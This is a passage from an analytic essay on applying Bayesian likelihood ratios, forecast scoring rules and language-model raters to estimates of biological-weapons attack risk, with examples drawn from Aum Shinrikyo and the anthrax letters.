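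The next largest gap, 4 dB, is over whether a lone attacker counts against the organisation hypothesis. Adopting the second analyst's view of the letters, with everything else in the worked example unchanged, lowers the probability of the skill hypothesis from 75% to 56%. The yearly probability of attack falls only from 0.22% to 0.20%, because the assumed attack rates under the skill and organisation hypotheses are so similar. The disagreement about the letters is therefore worth debating if a group wants to know what stops small actors. If it only wants the yearly probability, the attack rate under the skill hypothesis matters far more. For this reason, the coordinator's list should include the rates and priors as well as the likelihood ratios.

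After the discussion, each analyst should independently revise the disputed ratios and record the reason for any change. If two analysts still disagree, the report should give both totals, because averaging them would hide the disagreement that the review was meant to find.

### What can be scored

Predictions about trials can be scored within a year or two. Before the next laboratory trial, each analyst could state separate probabilities that AI at least doubles the success rate, that AI users complete a named intermediate step sooner, and that expert reviewers find the models' advice sound. These probabilities should follow from the analyst's own hypotheses. An analyst who gives the knowledge hypothesis a 4% probability, and thinks a large uplift is likely only if that hypothesis is true, cannot consistently expect a large uplift.

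In Edwards's report, Phillips trained his editors with a scoring rule that would work here too. If an analyst gave probability *p* to what actually happened, the score is

100 + 332.19 × log₁₀ *p*.

Under this scoring rule, giving 50% to one of two outcomes scores zero. Giving it 90% scores 85 if it happens and −232 if it does not, and giving it 99% scores 99 or −564. Analysts get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe, and they lose heavily if they are almost certain and wrong.

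Accurate predictions of trial results would show that an analyst understands how AI helps novices, but they would be little evidence that the same analyst can estimate how many groups will attempt an attack. Some intermediate events would help test that estimate, such as whether investigators disclose a new attempt by a small group during a stated period. Disclosure depends on secrecy and police work as well as on the number of attempts, so analysts would have to agree in advance how to interpret a period with no disclosures.

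Analysts cannot score the yearly probability in any useful time, because years without an attack barely distinguish a rate of 0.2% from one of 0.5%. Even an attack in 2027 would favour the higher rate by only 2.5 to 1, or 4 dB. It would rightly change policy, but it would not show that an analyst who said 0.2% had reasoned badly.

### Language models as coders and judges

A language model can read hundreds of documents and rate each one under every hypothesis, but its ratings can depend on its instructions. López and colleagues used two AI agents to code articles, one instructed to read charitably and the other sceptically, and the agents disagreed about half of the observations. That disagreement shows how much a coding can depend on the instructions, and it is not an error rate.

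Judging *how strongly* an observation favours one side is harder, especially in the biological weapons cases, because a model has probably been trained on the scholarly literature about Aum Shinrikyo and the anthrax letters, including its conclusions. When an analyst asks the model how probable Aum's failure would be if knowledge were the main obstacle, the answer may reflect what scholars already believe about the case. Entering that answer as a likelihood would then count their conclusions as new evidence. Human specialists have the same weakness, but they can say what they have read.

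Analysts should therefore try a model on problems with known answers first. The tribe problem would work if analysts changed its numbers so that the model could not recall the published solution. They can also run two quick consistency checks. First, if the model estimates that an observation is four times as probable under skill as under knowledge, it should give one quarter when asked for the ratio of knowledge to skill. Second, adding irrelevant detail to the description of an observation should leave the ratio unchanged. Edwards's team failed a version of the second check when they tried to estimate the probability of their reports directly. Trivial details, such as the flowers on a cake, changed the answer, so they switched to ratios.

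If a model passed such checks, the analysts would be justified in using it to find items they had overlooked, or in treating it as one more independent rater. Ten runs of the same model would not count as ten raters, because they would have the same training and probably make the same mistakes.

### When words serve better

Schweitzer set out conditions for using the CIA's method, which also help to show when to avoid numbers. The possible outcomes should be distinct, the evidence should be plentiful, and the event should produce warning signs. He warned that when information is sparse, each item strongly affects the result. He also considered the agency's procedure too slow for a crisis.

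Biological weapons only partly meet these conditions. The three obstacles form distinct hypotheses once an analyst defines them as a ranking, but there are few cases, and secrecy hides most of the warning signs. Explicit ratios are worth the effort where people disagree about a few important observations and can explain their judgements. If an analyst cannot explain why a ratio is 5 instead of 50, or if the hypotheses keep changing during the discussion, giving a number will mostly hide the confusion.

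A written comparison is better in that situation, provided the author says, for each important observation, how surprising it would be under every rival hypothesis, which other observations share its source, and what would change the author's mind. For example, the sentence "We would expect Aum's failure if skill or organisation is the main obstacle, and expect it somewhat less if knowledge is" conveys most of what the likelihoods of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3 do, without looking like a measurement.

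Bennett describes a compromise in which analysts work through all the evidence formally, discuss only the weightiest items in the main text, and put the rest in an online appendix. Readers can then follow the argument, and critics can still find any likelihood ratio they want to dispute.
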